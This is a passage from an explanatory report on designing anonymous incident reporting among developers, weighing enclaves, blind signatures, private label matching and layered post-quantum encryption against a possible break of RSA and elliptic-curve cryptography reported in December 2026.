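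In the cryptographic design, a dishonest peer exposes one conversation, whereas a flaw in the enclave's chip could expose every list and report at once, perhaps without anyone noticing. A compromise is to use the enclave only to count how many developers hold each label, so that the developers can merge rare labels. A flaw would then expose the lists but no reports. In either version, the employer still starts with a pool of 12 people.

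### What would survive a mathematical breakthrough

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the standards that NIST, the US standards institute, has set for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers (post-quantum cryptography). Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

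Outsiders have tried to infer from the National Security Agency's advisory of 2 December which cryptography is affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed, and that RSA and larger curves may work as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred those alternatives. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, points out that officials have not said that current encryption is broken.

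The six developers can prepare for the worst case without knowing who is right. In that case, somebody records all the traffic today and can later factor RSA keys and compute secret exponents.

| Recorded today | What the attacker could learn later |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Nothing about who collected them, though the attacker could forge new ones |
| A query with one label | Nothing, because all 400 labels fit |
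| A query with several labels under one exponent | The labels |
| Scrambled lists and the answers to queries | Every member's list, under that week's pseudonym |
| Messages encrypted with elliptic curves alone | Who wrote to whom, and what they said |
| Messages that also have post-quantum encryption | Nothing, unless that encryption fails too |

Blinding hides a token's message from the issuer because some blinding factor could turn any message into the number the issuer saw. *RFC 9474*, the specification for RSA blind signatures, warns that this requires a properly made key. In the earlier toy example, modulo 33, the public exponent was 3. If a dishonest issuer publishes 5 instead, a blinding factor raised to the fifth power can be only 1, 10, 23 or 32. The message 5 then always reaches the issuer as 5, 16, 17 or 28, and the message 10 as 1, 10, 23 or 32, so the issuer can tell them apart.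 The box's tokens contain long random numbers that nobody could guess, so the issuer has no likely messages to test. If the issuers blindly signed incident labels, they could use a bad key to narrow down the 400 possibilities, unless the software added something random to each label first.

A query with one label is safe for a similar reason, since every label could produce the value sent under some exponent. *RFC 9497* states that the input stays secret even from a server with unlimited computing power. But sending two labels under the same exponent can reveal both. In the toy example of private matching, where the reporter sent 18 and 16, only two of the six ordered pairs of known labels fit: 4 and 9 with the exponent 3, or 9 and 13 with the exponent 10. The vocabulary of 400 labels has 159,600 ordered pairs, few enough to test every one, and in a full-sized group almost certainly only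 the true pair would fit. The box therefore queries one label at a time, and software that queried several would need a fresh exponent for each.

The lists have no such protection. As on the journalists' network, the attacker could recover a key from a recorded answer and then test every label. Changing the key every week doesn't help if the attacker has recorded answers every week. Matching between two parties cannot hide both sides' inputs from an attacker with unlimited computing power, so a designer has to choose whom to protect, and this design protects the person asking. For an engineer, an exposed list is less dangerous than an exposed report, because every member keeps a list and it shows only which failures someone has seen. The employer mostly knows about those failures already, so rivals would learn more from the lists than the employer would.

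Losing the encryption around the messages would do the most damage, because an attacker who could remove each mix's layer from recorded traffic could trace the report from the peer's mailbox back to the reporter's home. The design therefore needs post-quantum encryption on every layer from the first day. Valsorda notes that the agency now accepts a combination of post-quantum and elliptic-curve encryption, and an attacker would have to break both to read a message. The combination adds about a kilobyte per layer, which hourly packets can easily carry.

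Post-quantum encryption also rests on assumptions. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in its standards. Otto reports that Anthropic found a new but impractical attack on the mathematics behind two of them, and is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an earlier attack, found by a model, that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.
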